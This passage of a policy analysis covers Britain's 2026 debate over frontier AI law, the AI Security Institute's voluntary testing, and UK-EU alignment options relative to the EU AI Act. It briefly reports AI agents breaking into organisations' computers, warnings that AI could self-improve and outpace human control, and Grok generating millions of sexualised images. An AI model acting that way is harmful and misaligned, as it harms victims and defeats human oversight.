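
The day before the hearing, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the past few weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models. He said the Institute was now testing the latest generation and gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon as his example. He did not mention Anthropic. The statement shows that persuasion can work, but ministers may have to repeat it whenever a company changes its mind.

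Narayan defended this emphasis on expertise in a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. The comparison supports his point that a law is useless if nobody can enforce it. But the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent right to examine a model.

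Parliament also has less control over the Institute than it would have over a body created by statute, because no law sets out the Institute's duties or how it must account for them. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though a slow reply proves little by itself.

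### AI Growth Labs

One of Labour's plans would relax rules for AI. In October 2025 the government proposed "AI Growth Labs", in which companies could test AI products under supervision while the government temporarily suspended or changed particular regulations. It suggested starting in fields such as healthcare, transport, professional services and manufacturing. If a trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent.

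The regulatory sandboxes that EU members must run mainly help companies work out how to comply with the law. A Growth Lab would go further and change the law for its participants. A hospital might, for instance, be able to test a system that does part of a task that current rules reserve for clinicians. The government said the labs could not change some protections, including fundamental rights, consumer protection and workers' rights.

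The plan makes sense if old rules are blocking useful products for no good reason, though it does little about dangerous models. Ministers would also need powers from Parliament to switch off requirements in Acts of Parliament, so the approach would sometimes need legislation even though it avoids a general AI law.

### The AI bill that never came

Labour had promised more than this in its 2024 election manifesto, which committed to "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. The wording was cautious, and the list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

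For a few months a bill still looked likely. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the Institute into a body independent of ministers. The plan was narrow and included nothing like the AI Act's rules for recruiters or banks.

The government delayed its AI bill repeatedly in 2025. In February, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed it, partly to stay in line with Donald Trump's new administration. By June they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, and did not expect to introduce it for at least another year. Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass, because musicians, writers and publishers were already fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission.

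Kyle left the post in September 2025. That December, ministers signalled that a general AI bill was unlikely and that they would deal with particular harms instead. The same month, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The government never formally withdrew its promise of a bill, but by then it had no date or draft for one, and no minister was publicly pressing for it.

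### Autumn 2026

The debate reopened after AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during the summer. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The same month, the government said its existing framework might not always be enough. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers also wanted emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems.

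Some ministers sounded less open to a new law than others. At Labour's conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He reasoned that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

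This was a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can bring a civil claim against a developer that trains a model on their work without permission, but a developer is free to train on licensed material or its own. More importantly, British copyright law does not stop anyone from training a model in California and then offering it to British customers. Getty Images dropped the training part of its case against Stability AI in the English courts because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

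Andy Burnham focused mainly on seeking an international agreement. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, in September, he promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. According to Koopman, Burnham wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home.

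On 30 November he gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
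- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during the presidency. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with testing.

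The AI Security Institute and Burnham each wrote a letter around the time of the hearing. The Institute's letter, dated 29 November, was addressed to Burnham. He reads out its warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026). The Institute called this judgement highly uncertain. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's office published his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), on the evening of the hearing.

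At the hearing, Burnham went further on independent checks than the official summary does. Byrne's transcript shows him suggesting that the outside experts might work inside the AI labs. He also said that people in the industry, not only governments, had told him intervention was needed.

A G20 agreement would not by itself give those experts a right to enter a lab. The group's declarations are political promises, so each country would still have to pass a law or rely on companies to cooperate, as Burnham's comparison with 2008 implies. Britain will have to consider a domestic law again if the Compact succeeds, though it would then have the advantage that other countries may be legislating too. If the talks fail, Britain will have lost at least a year waiting for them.

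### Reynolds says no

Burnham's warning came six days before a BBC interview with Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. Constantin reported that Reynolds rejected a national law because Britain might lose access to the leading models, and that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, which he thought would be counterproductive. Officials similarly feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Much of Reynolds's case depends on whether American companies or the US government would really withhold models.

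Reynolds's other arguments are weaker. He said that no single country could pass such a law. Parliament could, and the US state of California already has a law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He may have meant that a law in one country would not achieve much. He also said that it wasn't as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away", according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). But supporters of compulsory testing need only believe that it would catch some dangers that voluntary testing might miss.

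Reynolds also warned against having rules but nobody to regulate. Britain has few frontier AI developers of its own, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British law could also apply to foreign companies that sell in Britain.

Reynolds defended the existing system of oversight by sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). That system can deal with a biased CV ranker or an unsafe medical device. It is much less suited to the danger Burnham described, in which AI improves itself with little human involvement, because this could happen inside a developer's own systems before any bank, hospital or employer used the product.

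The two ministers' positions are only just compatible. Burnham wants independent experts to check the developers' work, and Reynolds does not want British law to require these checks. Both positions can be government policy if the checks remain voluntary until there is an international agreement.

### New powers in a cyber security bill

When Reynolds ruled out a frontier AI law, the government was already asking Parliament for some power over AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mainly protect essential services such as energy, water and health. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

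On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. This fits Narayan's statement to Parliament a week earlier that the government was looking at how to identify near misses and reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

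In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also objects that the government introduced the clause late, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

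The reach of the powers will depend heavily on later regulations. On Smith's reading, Britain would have a limited form of compulsory testing, for models that matter to essential services, despite Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing before release. Narrower regulations might require little more than reports after incidents. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November, so developers do not yet have to test models or report incidents under it.

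### The dispute over a binding law

People in the campaign for a binding law want different things. Some are mainly worried about the most powerful models. Their best argument is Anthropic's refusal in September, which showed that a company can leave the voluntary system just when its newest model most needs testing. Constantin reported that Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, says Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. His committee had published a report on AI safety in mid-November, and he told Burnham that the four guardrails echoed many of the report's principles. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has also called for testing before release to become the norm, though that need not mean a legal duty.

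Anneliese Dodds, another Labour MP, cited the chatbot Grok in arguing for stronger rules. She told the Commons in May that the Institute's work had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. This is strong evidence that the voluntary system did not protect the public from that harm. It supports compulsory testing less strongly, because tests would have helped only if they had covered such images and someone had the power to act on the results.

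Other supporters want a general law covering everyday uses of AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced a private member's bill that would create an AI authority and put principles like those in the 2023 white paper into law. A Lords speech in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) made a similar case, and also called for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI and for labelling to help protect creative work. Such a law would affect far more companies than Kyle's plan and come closer to the AI Act in scope, if not in detail.

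The parties' 2024 election platforms are only a rough guide to where they stand now. Labour promised binding rules for the biggest developers, but its ministers now oppose them, while some of its MPs press for them. The Conservatives, who had created the system of voluntary testing and regulation by sector, had accepted that binding rules for the most capable models might eventually be necessary. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors. The Greens went furthest towards Europe, promising to align Britain's approach with its neighbours'. Reform UK promised to scrap the EU-derived laws that Britain had kept after Brexit, so it would be unlikely to support adopting a new one. The argument inside Labour matters most for now, because Labour controls what the government puts before Parliament.

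### Refusing the Act and refusing any AI law

Britain rejected the EU AI Act in November and a frontier AI law of its own in December. The two decisions affect different companies. Adopting the Act would impose new duties on the maker of the CV ranker and on employers who use it. The law Labour promised in 2024 would have covered neither, and would have applied only to perhaps half a dozen developers, most of them American.

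Opponents of alignment object that Britain would have no vote on the EU's rules and that the rules would burden ordinary businesses. Neither objection applies to a short British statute on testing, which Parliament could write and amend as it liked.

It is therefore consistent to refuse the Act and support a British law. Labour's manifesto did not promise to adopt the EU's rules, so the government broke no promise on AI by refusing the Act. The manifesto did commit to a law on frontier AI, which Reynolds rejected.

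## Where has Britain agreed to follow EU rules since 2025, and where does AI stand?

In November 2026, the same month it ruled out accommodating the EU AI Act, the British government agreed to follow EU law on most of what happens to food between the farm and the shop. It also agreed to link Britain's carbon market to the EU's, under EU rules. In both fields, Britain is to adopt future EU rules as well as current ones. The two sides agreed only to cooperate on AI.

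AI is an exception to Britain's move towards EU rules, but Britain has no general policy of following them. The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) describes dynamic alignment as a sovereign choice to align in particular sectors, and most sectors remain outside it. Britain can also follow EU rules without promising to. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers accept goods that meet EU requirements as meeting British ones, and they can stop doing so at any time.

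### From the Common Understanding to the second summit

The first summit, in London in May 2025, produced a security and defence partnership, a joint statement and a Common Understanding. The Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK relations* (2026) describes the joint statement as largely a recital of international issues on which the two sides already agreed. The Common Understanding was more practical and committed them to negotiate in several areas. The government's reply to MPs in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026) lists food trade, emissions trading, energy, law enforcement and migration, and education and youth mobility, but not AI.

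The Common Understanding already contained the most controversial terms of the later agreements. It envisaged dynamic alignment, arbitration and a role for the EU's Court of Justice (Fella, 2026, *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*). Keir Starmer had therefore conceded these terms in principle eighteen months before Andy Burnham agreed the texts.

Food was an obvious place to start, because the trade had shrunk. The UK Government's *UK EU Summit Package Explainer* put food and farm exports to the EU 21% lower in 2024 than in 2018, and imports 7% lower. Even so, talks on food and carbon began only in November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Statement on UK-EU Relations* (2025). The UK Government's *Minutes of the fourth meeting of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership* (2026) show that by February 2026 Britain had finished negotiating its return to the Erasmus+ student exchange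 programme and was working with the EU towards an electricity agreement. That agreement would add a third field of dynamic alignment, but the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026) does not list it among the three agreements that the leaders concluded on 20 November.

| Agreement | What it would do | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading | Let companies trade carbon allowances across both markets | 1 January 2028 |
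| Food, animal and plant health, known as the SPS agreement | Apply EU rules in Britain and end routine border checks | 1 March 2028 |
| Youth experience scheme | Let 100,000 people under 31 from each side live, work or study on the other for up to three years | By January 2030 |

Of the three agreements, only those on food and carbon require Britain to keep following EU rules. Self (2026), in *Conservatives move to block Burnham’s EU bill in commons vote*, reported that Burnham had signed the agreements at the summit. However, the texts the two sides have since published are drafts that still need legal checks and translation before they can be signed. None of the agreements can enter into force until both sides have ratified all three, although Britain and the EU could agree to apply the food and carbon agreements provisionally before then.

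### How a new EU food rule would reach Britain

The draft text, the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, covers animal health and welfare, plant health, pesticides, food safety, labelling, organic produce, genetically modified organisms and materials that touch food. It also covers marketing standards for farm products, except wine and spirits. In these fields, the same rules must apply in Britain and the EU from the same date. Britain won some temporary exceptions, including one for precision breeding, a type of gene editing that England made easier to use after Brexit. Britain's rules on it are protected until October 2029.

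If the EU decided in 2029 to lower the limit on a toxic metal in baby food, British officials could give the European Commission evidence and objections while it prepared the rule. The government calls this "decision-shaping". Britain would have no vote in the Council or the European Parliament, so its influence would depend on sending good experts to Brussels early. It would also help pay for the EU agencies and information systems it took part in.

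Once the EU had adopted the new limit, adding it to the agreement would require Britain's consent. Britain could refuse, but the EU could then take what the draft calls "appropriate temporary measures". It might, for instance, bring back checks on British baby food. Parliament keeps the legal power to say no, but using it could hurt British exporters.

Britain and the EU might also disagree about a rule that Britain had already accepted. If they could not settle the dispute themselves, either could take it to an independent arbitration tribunal. The tribunal would decide the dispute, but the Court of Justice would interpret any EU law on which the decision depended, because the draft preserves the Court's exclusive jurisdiction over the meaning of EU law. If the losing side ignored the tribunal's decision, the other could suspend parts of the food agreement, the carbon agreement or the main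 Trade and Cooperation Agreement, so Britain could lose trade benefits in an unrelated field over a dispute about food.

The government has accepted this role for the Court on food and carbon, so its refusal to align on AI can't be based on a principle that the Court must never have a say in rules that apply in Britain.

Either side may leave the food agreement by giving notice. If it does so in the first ten years, it must pay the other side's costs of rebuilding the border checks, unless the tribunal has found the other side in serious and continuous breach. The youth scheme would end at the same time. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, less than eighteen months after the planned start, so a new government that wanted to leave would immediately face these costs.

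Food was also an easier field for alignment than AI. Britain inherited most of its food law from its time in the EU, but it inherited no comparable law on AI. Northern Ireland still applies much of the EU's food law under the Windsor Framework. In *Mapping the Windsor Framework and UK-EU Reset*, Doherty (2026) counted food, animal and plant rules under about 18 of the 47 subheadings in the Framework's main list of EU laws on goods. Bringing Great Britain under the same rules should simplify sending food to Northern Ireland as well as to France.

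### The carbon agreement

Under an emissions trading system, a government limits total emissions from power stations, factories and other large polluters. It issues allowances up to that limit, and each company must hand one over for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies that cut their emissions can sell the allowances they no longer need. Britain belonged to the EU's system as a member and has run its own since 2021.

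Linking the two emissions trading schemes would let a British steelmaker meet its obligations with an allowance bought from a German one. Both sides have to trust that an allowance stands for a real tonne of emissions, wherever it comes from. If Britain measured emissions loosely or issued extra allowances, it would weaken the EU's limit too. The link therefore relies partly on dynamic alignment, whereas two countries can trade food under different rules if they inspect it at the border.

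According to Fella, the two agreements have identical or similar provisions on alignment, consultation and disputes, including the Court's role in interpreting EU law. The carbon agreement covers far fewer rules and businesses than the other. It also excludes the EU's separate carbon price on road fuel and fuel for heating buildings, so Britain will not have to charge households under that scheme.

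The main gain for British industry is an exemption from the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of carbon-heavy goods such as steel and aluminium. The Cabinet Office says about £6.5 billion of British exports would be exempt. On both food and carbon, the EU could offer to drop a check or a charge at the border, but most AI software doesn't pass through border controls. The main burden for a British developer that sells to the EU is complying with the AI Act itself, which it would still have to do if Britain aligned.

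### How much the government expects to gain

The Cabinet Office projects that by 2040 the food agreement will add as much as £5.1 billion a year to the economy and raise farm exports to the EU by 16%. Its figure for carbon is up to £3.8 billion a year by the same date. Both sums are upper estimates for fourteen years from now, made by a government that is trying to pass a bill. Even the full £5.1 billion would be modest for the economy as a whole, since Edwicker gives the government's equivalent as an increase in GDP of up to 0.14%.

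The costs businesses already pay are firmer evidence. An export health certificate can cost £200 for each consignment, and if border staff select a salmon shipment for full sampling, the exporter can lose another £1,400 in fees, delays and spoiled fish. The Cabinet Office cites a survey of 600 small and medium-sized food manufacturers in which 55% of those exporting to the EU said the border requirements had reduced their profitability. The EU buys 58% of British food and drink exports, so exporters can't easily avoid these costs by selling elsewhere.

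Self reports a larger government claim, that the whole deal could be worth up to £17 billion a year. This is almost twice the detailed food and carbon estimates combined, so it must depend on either large gains from the rest of the package or a different method of calculation.

### The European Partnership Bill

The government introduced the European Partnership Bill on 26 November to carry out the food and carbon agreements. Ministers call it the "Cutting Costs" Bill. The Commons was due to hold its second reading, the first full debate on the principle of a bill, on 7 December.

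The UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill* would give ministers two ways to adopt an EU rule. With "implementation regulations", they would write the rule into British law in their own words. With "adoption regulations", they would designate an EU regulation or decision, and the EU's text would have legal force in Britain. Later EU amendments to that text would also apply unless ministers provided otherwise.

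With automatic updating, if a minister had designated the EU's regulation on contaminants in 2028, the lower limit for baby food could take effect the following year without new British regulations, provided that the agreement required Britain to apply it. This would keep British and EU rules aligned and save a great deal of drafting, but MPs might never vote on the change.

Ministers could go further than the agreements require when writing implementation regulations. They could add whatever they thought expedient to support an EU rule, or extend the rule to cases the agreement does not cover, if this was for consistency or to reduce costs and inconvenience. The devolved governments could also use this power, within limits.

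The Conservatives tabled an amendment that called the bill "an unacceptable surrender of sovereignty" and a "blank cheque" for future EU laws, whether or not those laws suited Britain. They also objected that British courts would have to follow the Court of Justice when interpreting British law. This objection is partly right, because the draft food agreement aims for uniform interpretation of the shared rules, but neither agreement extends that aim to the rest of British law.

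Hamish Falconer, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that its opponents were protecting a "broken status quo" of red tape and higher costs, according to Self. His reply is a reasonable case for the food agreement, but it does not address the complaint about Parliament. Burnham argued in an article for GB News that the deal kept to Labour's manifesto, with no return to the customs union, the single market or free movement.

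There are too many EU rules for Parliament to realistically debate each one in full. In the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026), the committee's chair, Lord Stirrup, says witnesses told members that the food agreement alone might bring at least 780 pieces of EU law a year within scope, or fifteen a week. Many would be technical, such as a new residue limit for one pesticide, and few MPs would want to debate them. The committee wanted Parliament to have the staff and procedures to identify the important laws, and wanted the government to track EU plans early, while Brussels might still change them.

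The objection is stronger for the few rules that are politically important. By the time such a rule reached Westminster, the EU would have settled its wording. MPs could accept it or risk retaliation, but they could not amend it. When Britain was a member, EU regulations also applied without a vote at Westminster, but British ministers and members of the European Parliament had helped make them.

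Clause 11 of the bill sets out a process for bringing further treaties, beyond those on food and carbon, under the same powers. If a later government made a treaty with the EU on AI, it could seek to add that treaty and then use adoption regulations to give legal force to the AI Act and the EU's later amendments. Britain would still need regulators to apply the Act, but Parliament would not need to pass a complete British version of it. The government is not planning such a treaty, but once the bill is law, reversing the refusal on AI could take less new legislation than it would today.

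### What the leaders agreed on AI

In the November joint statement, both sides recognise that AI could transform the world economy and promise to promote the technology's safe and responsible development and use in the run-up to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Edwicker places the promise next to a commitment to coordinate more closely on global economic policy. AI therefore came up partly as an international problem on which Burnham wanted European support. The promise does not require either side to change its laws.

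The Digital Partnership, which Britain and the EU intend to launch early in 2027, could be more practical. Besides AI safety, digital wallets and quantum computing, Shepherd lists trust services, such as electronic signatures, and secure communications networks among the possible subjects. Edwicker adds online safety. The EU already has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. These are political arrangements for regular meetings and joint projects, and none obliges the partner to copy EU law. If Britain's follows the same model, Britain will be able to join it and still refuse to align with the AI Act.

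The phrase "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy" appears in a passage on science, research, technology and innovation, so it covers more than AI. Burnham can use it to answer domestic critics of the reset who warn that a partnership on AI will lead Britain to adopt the AI Act, since it shows that the EU has agreed in writing to cooperate without common rules. Britain also remains free to decide whether to pass its own frontier AI law.

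The EU also benefits from the phrase. It can keep enforcing the AI Act against British companies that sell there, and can amend the Act without consulting London. It has not promised to accept a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in place of a check that the Act requires. Nor has it offered Britain an early say over digital rules, as it has over the food rules that Britain has promised to follow.

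The phrase offers weaker protection than it may seem to. It is in a joint statement, not a treaty, and the EU could still ask for alignment in return for something more valuable than a Digital Partnership. The wording would not stop Britain from agreeing. Ministers describe dynamic alignment on food as a sovereign choice, and a future government could say the same about AI.

### Cooperation between regulators

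British and EU regulators already cooperate on digital matters under several separate arrangements. In May 2024 Ofcom and the European Commission signed an arrangement on online safety that lets their staff share expertise on subjects such as protecting children and assessing how platforms recommend content. Britain and the EU also negotiated an agreement to help their competition authorities cooperate, which Britain expected to sign in February 2026. This agreement matters for technology because the same few American companies face competition cases in both London and Brussels.

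The arrangement for personal data is stronger, somewhere between cooperation and alignment. Since 2021 the Commission has recognised British data protection as adequate, so companies can send personal data from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards. In December 2025 it renewed that decision for six years. Britain doesn't have to copy each change in EU data law, and it loosened some of its own rules in 2025. But the Commission can withdraw its recognition if British protection falls too far below the EU's, which gives Britain a strong reason to limit how far it diverges.

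Britain's contacts with the EU on AI are looser. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute belong to an international network of public bodies that work on testing advanced models. The network first met in November 2024. British researchers have also had access to the EU's Horizon Europe research programme since January 2024, and members of the British and European parliaments meet twice a year (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026).

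In September 2026 techUK proposed a direct "AI assurance partnership" between the Institute and the AI Office, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). The idea is sensible because both bodies study the same few models, but sharing their findings would be difficult. The AI Act allows the Commission to pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it, but the Institute is not a regulator. The Institute also gets early access to models because developers trust it, and they might offer less if their test results could reach the AI Office, which has the power to fine them.

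## Which closer relationships with the EU would bring the AI Act with them?

Britain would have to adopt the whole AI Act if it joined the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Looser relationships could bring in part of the Act, mainly the rules on AI inside physical products such as medical devices and machinery. The table lists the relationships from loosest to closest.

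| Relationship | Would the Act follow? | Legal route | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sector agreements | Only where a sector's own rules include it | The EU laws listed in each agreement | Britain, on food and carbon |
| Mutual recognition of conformity assessment | Not in British law, though exports must meet it | An agreement under Article 39 of the Act | Canada and Japan, for other goods |
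| Customs union | Not through tariffs, but possibly for products | A clause on technical barriers to trade | Turkey |
| Single market for goods only | Yes for AI in products, unclear for software sold alone | A shared rulebook for goods | Northern Ireland |
| Swiss model | Not as a whole, but probably for some products | Updates to the agreement on product tests | Switzerland |
| European Economic Area | Yes | A decision of the EEA Joint Committee | Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein |
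| Full membership | Yes | Direct effect as an EU regulation | The 27 member states |

### Sector agreements and product tests

A sector agreement commits Britain only to the EU laws it lists, so agreements on food, carbon or electricity need not include the AI Act. A technology deal could be even less binding. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, suggested a UK-EU partnership like the Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain had signed with the United States, according to Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. The American deal is a memorandum that commits neither country to the other's laws, and a similar deal with the EU would not require Britain to align with the AI Act.

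Britain is more likely to take on the Act through an agreement that seems to have little to do with AI. To get makers of hospital equipment the border-free trade that food exporters are due to have, Britain would probably have to follow the EU's regulation on medical devices. In the EU, a scanner that uses AI to find tumours must meet both that regulation and the AI Act. German manufacturers would object if their British competitors had to meet only the medical devices regulation.

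For machinery the link would be more direct, because the EU is to write the Act's requirements into machinery law. If Britain promised to follow that law as it changed, it would take on the AI requirements even if the agreement never mentioned the AI Act. The European Union and the UK's *And there are different options* (2026) warned that European integration creates entanglements across economic life that are not obvious at first, and this would be one of them.

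An agreement to recognise product tests would require less of Britain. The EU has such agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States, which let approved bodies in those countries check certain goods against EU rules. None of the five had to adopt EU product law for its own market. Under a similar agreement on AI, a British assessor could check a scanner against the AI Act before the maker exported it, and British law would not have to change.

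This would be useful to makers of medical devices and some biometric systems, but not to the maker of the CV ranker, which needs no outside assessor. The EU might also refuse, as it did in the 2020 trade talks when Britain asked for broad recognition of its product tests. Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, questioned why the EU should help Britain remain a certification hub for the European market.

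### A customs union, or a single market for goods

A customs union with the EU that dealt only with tariffs would not bring in the AI Act. Members of a customs union charge no tariffs on each other's goods and the same tariffs on goods from elsewhere. Most AI software crosses borders tariff-free, and the Trade and Cooperation Agreement already bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between Britain and the EU.

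Turkey's customs union with the EU goes further, because the 1995 decision that completed it also required Turkey to adopt EU laws on technical barriers to trade. In practice, this meant adopting a large part of EU product law without a vote on any of it. Britain might want similar terms, because customs officers can hold up a machine they think breaks safety rules even if there is no tariff on it. The EU could then argue that Britain must adopt the AI Act too, since the Act also sets requirements for products and relies on the CE mark.

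In 2018 Theresa May's government proposed a closer relationship with the EU, known as the Chequers plan, in which Britain would have followed a common rulebook for goods and set its own rules for services. EU leaders rejected it that September, partly because services account for much of the value of modern goods, so a British manufacturer might benefit from looser rules on services and still sell its goods freely across the EU. AI strengthens this objection, because the software in a surgical robot can matter as much as the hardware.

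If the EU did agree to a single market for goods, Britain would almost certainly have to apply the Act to AI in toys, lifts and medical devices. Software sold on its own would be harder to classify. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that began in the English courts, that supplying software by download under a permanent licence could count as a sale of goods. The ruling concerned the EU's law on commercial agents and would not decide the meaning of a new treaty. But on similar reasoning, a program that ranks CVs might fall under the Act in Britain if sold with a permanent licence but not if sold by subscription. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the matter explicitly.

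### Switzerland

Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA. It takes part in some areas of the single market through more than 100 agreements, none of which obliges it to adopt the AI Act. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided not to copy the Act. Instead, it would ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. It would reserve general rules for matters close to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council asked for draft legislation by the end of 2026.

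Britain signed the same convention in September 2024, so the two countries have made broadly similar choices. The convention sets principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each country decide how to carry them out. It has no equivalent of the Act's conformity assessments or CE marks.

The Swiss experience with medical devices suggests that a country can match EU rules and still lose access. Under an agreement signed in 1999, the EU accepts Swiss conformity assessments for about 20 groups of products, mostly because Swiss product law is equivalent to its own. Switzerland had already rewritten its medical device rules to match the new EU rules when those took effect in May 2021. The EU still declined to update that part of the agreement, because the two sides had not settled a wider dispute over the legal framework for Swiss access.

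Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives inside the EU, and those that needed an outside assessment had to get it from an EU body. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, put the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a settlement in December 2024. Switzerland would follow changes to EU law in the fields the settlement covers, including the recognition of product tests, and would accept arbitration on terms much like those in Britain's food agreement. It would also pay 350 million francs a year from 2030 to 2036, largely to support poorer parts of the EU. Swiss voters are expected to have the final say.

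The settlement does not require Switzerland to adopt the AI Act as a whole. But as the EU adds AI requirements to its laws on particular products, Switzerland will probably need equivalent requirements for the EU to keep accepting Swiss tests of those products. Under the Swiss model, Britain would therefore have much more freedom to set its own AI rules for recruitment software than for machinery.

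### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

The three EEA countries have much less choice. The EU labelled the AI Act a text "with EEA relevance", meaning it expects them to apply it too. The Act binds them only once the EEA Joint Committee, in which they sit with the EU, adds it to the EEA Agreement, and the committee had not done so by the end of 2025. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the Act, which gives the three countries another regulation to incorporate.

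Norway began preparing its own law before the committee had decided to add the Act to the EEA Agreement. In June 2025 its government opened a consultation on a bill to bring the whole Act into Norwegian law, with the communications regulator, Nkom, as the lead supervisor. It hoped to have the law in force by late summer 2026. It is unclear how far the bill or the committee's decision has progressed since 2025, but Norway clearly intended to adopt the Act. Iceland and Liechtenstein depend on the same decision and must also arrange for national authorities to enforce the Act.

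An EEA country can refuse a new EU law, but the affected part of the EEA Agreement may then be suspended. In 2011 Norway's government said it would refuse an EU directive on postal services. A new government dropped the refusal two years later, before any suspension. As an EEA member, Britain would have the same formal right to refuse the AI Act but would risk the same kind of suspension.

The EEA countries and the EU must also decide who will police general-purpose models. The AI Office does this within the EU, but Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are reluctant to take binding orders from EU bodies. In 2016 they dealt with a similar problem in financial supervision by having their own enforcement body, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, issue binding decisions based on drafts from the EU's supervisors. If the EEA used that method for AI and Britain joined, a London developer could receive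 a decision that the AI Office had largely written. Britain's AI Security Institute could still test models but would not have the final say on whether a developer had complied.

Norway's commitment to EU rules has not prevented it from working with Britain. In their November statement on AI, the two governments said they would explore whether the Institute and AI Norway, a government body, could share methods for testing advanced models. The statement creates no legal obligations and leaves each side's other international agreements unaffected. Norway can therefore adopt the Act while Britain refuses it, without either breaking the terms of their cooperation.

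### Full membership

If Britain rejoined the EU, the Act would apply directly, though Munchau accepts that Britain might get transitional periods. These can be long. Poland joined in 2004 and had until the end of 2015 to meet EU standards on urban waste water. A delay of that length would matter a great deal in AI, although Britain would have less reason to ask for one if its companies had already adapted to the Act to sell in the EU.

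Permanent exceptions are rarer, but the Act contains some. Ireland and Denmark are exempt from some of its limits on police use of biometric AI, including live facial recognition, because they have opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing and justice. Britain had the same opt-out as Ireland when it was a member. If it regained the opt-out on rejoining, which is far from certain, British police might avoid some of the rules they would find hardest to accept. The exemption would not cover companies that sell recruitment software or general-purpose models.

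As an EU member, Britain would regain its vote in the Council and its seats in the European Parliament, so it could try to change the Act. In the EEA, it would have to apply the Act without having a vote.

### The EU's case against access without obligations

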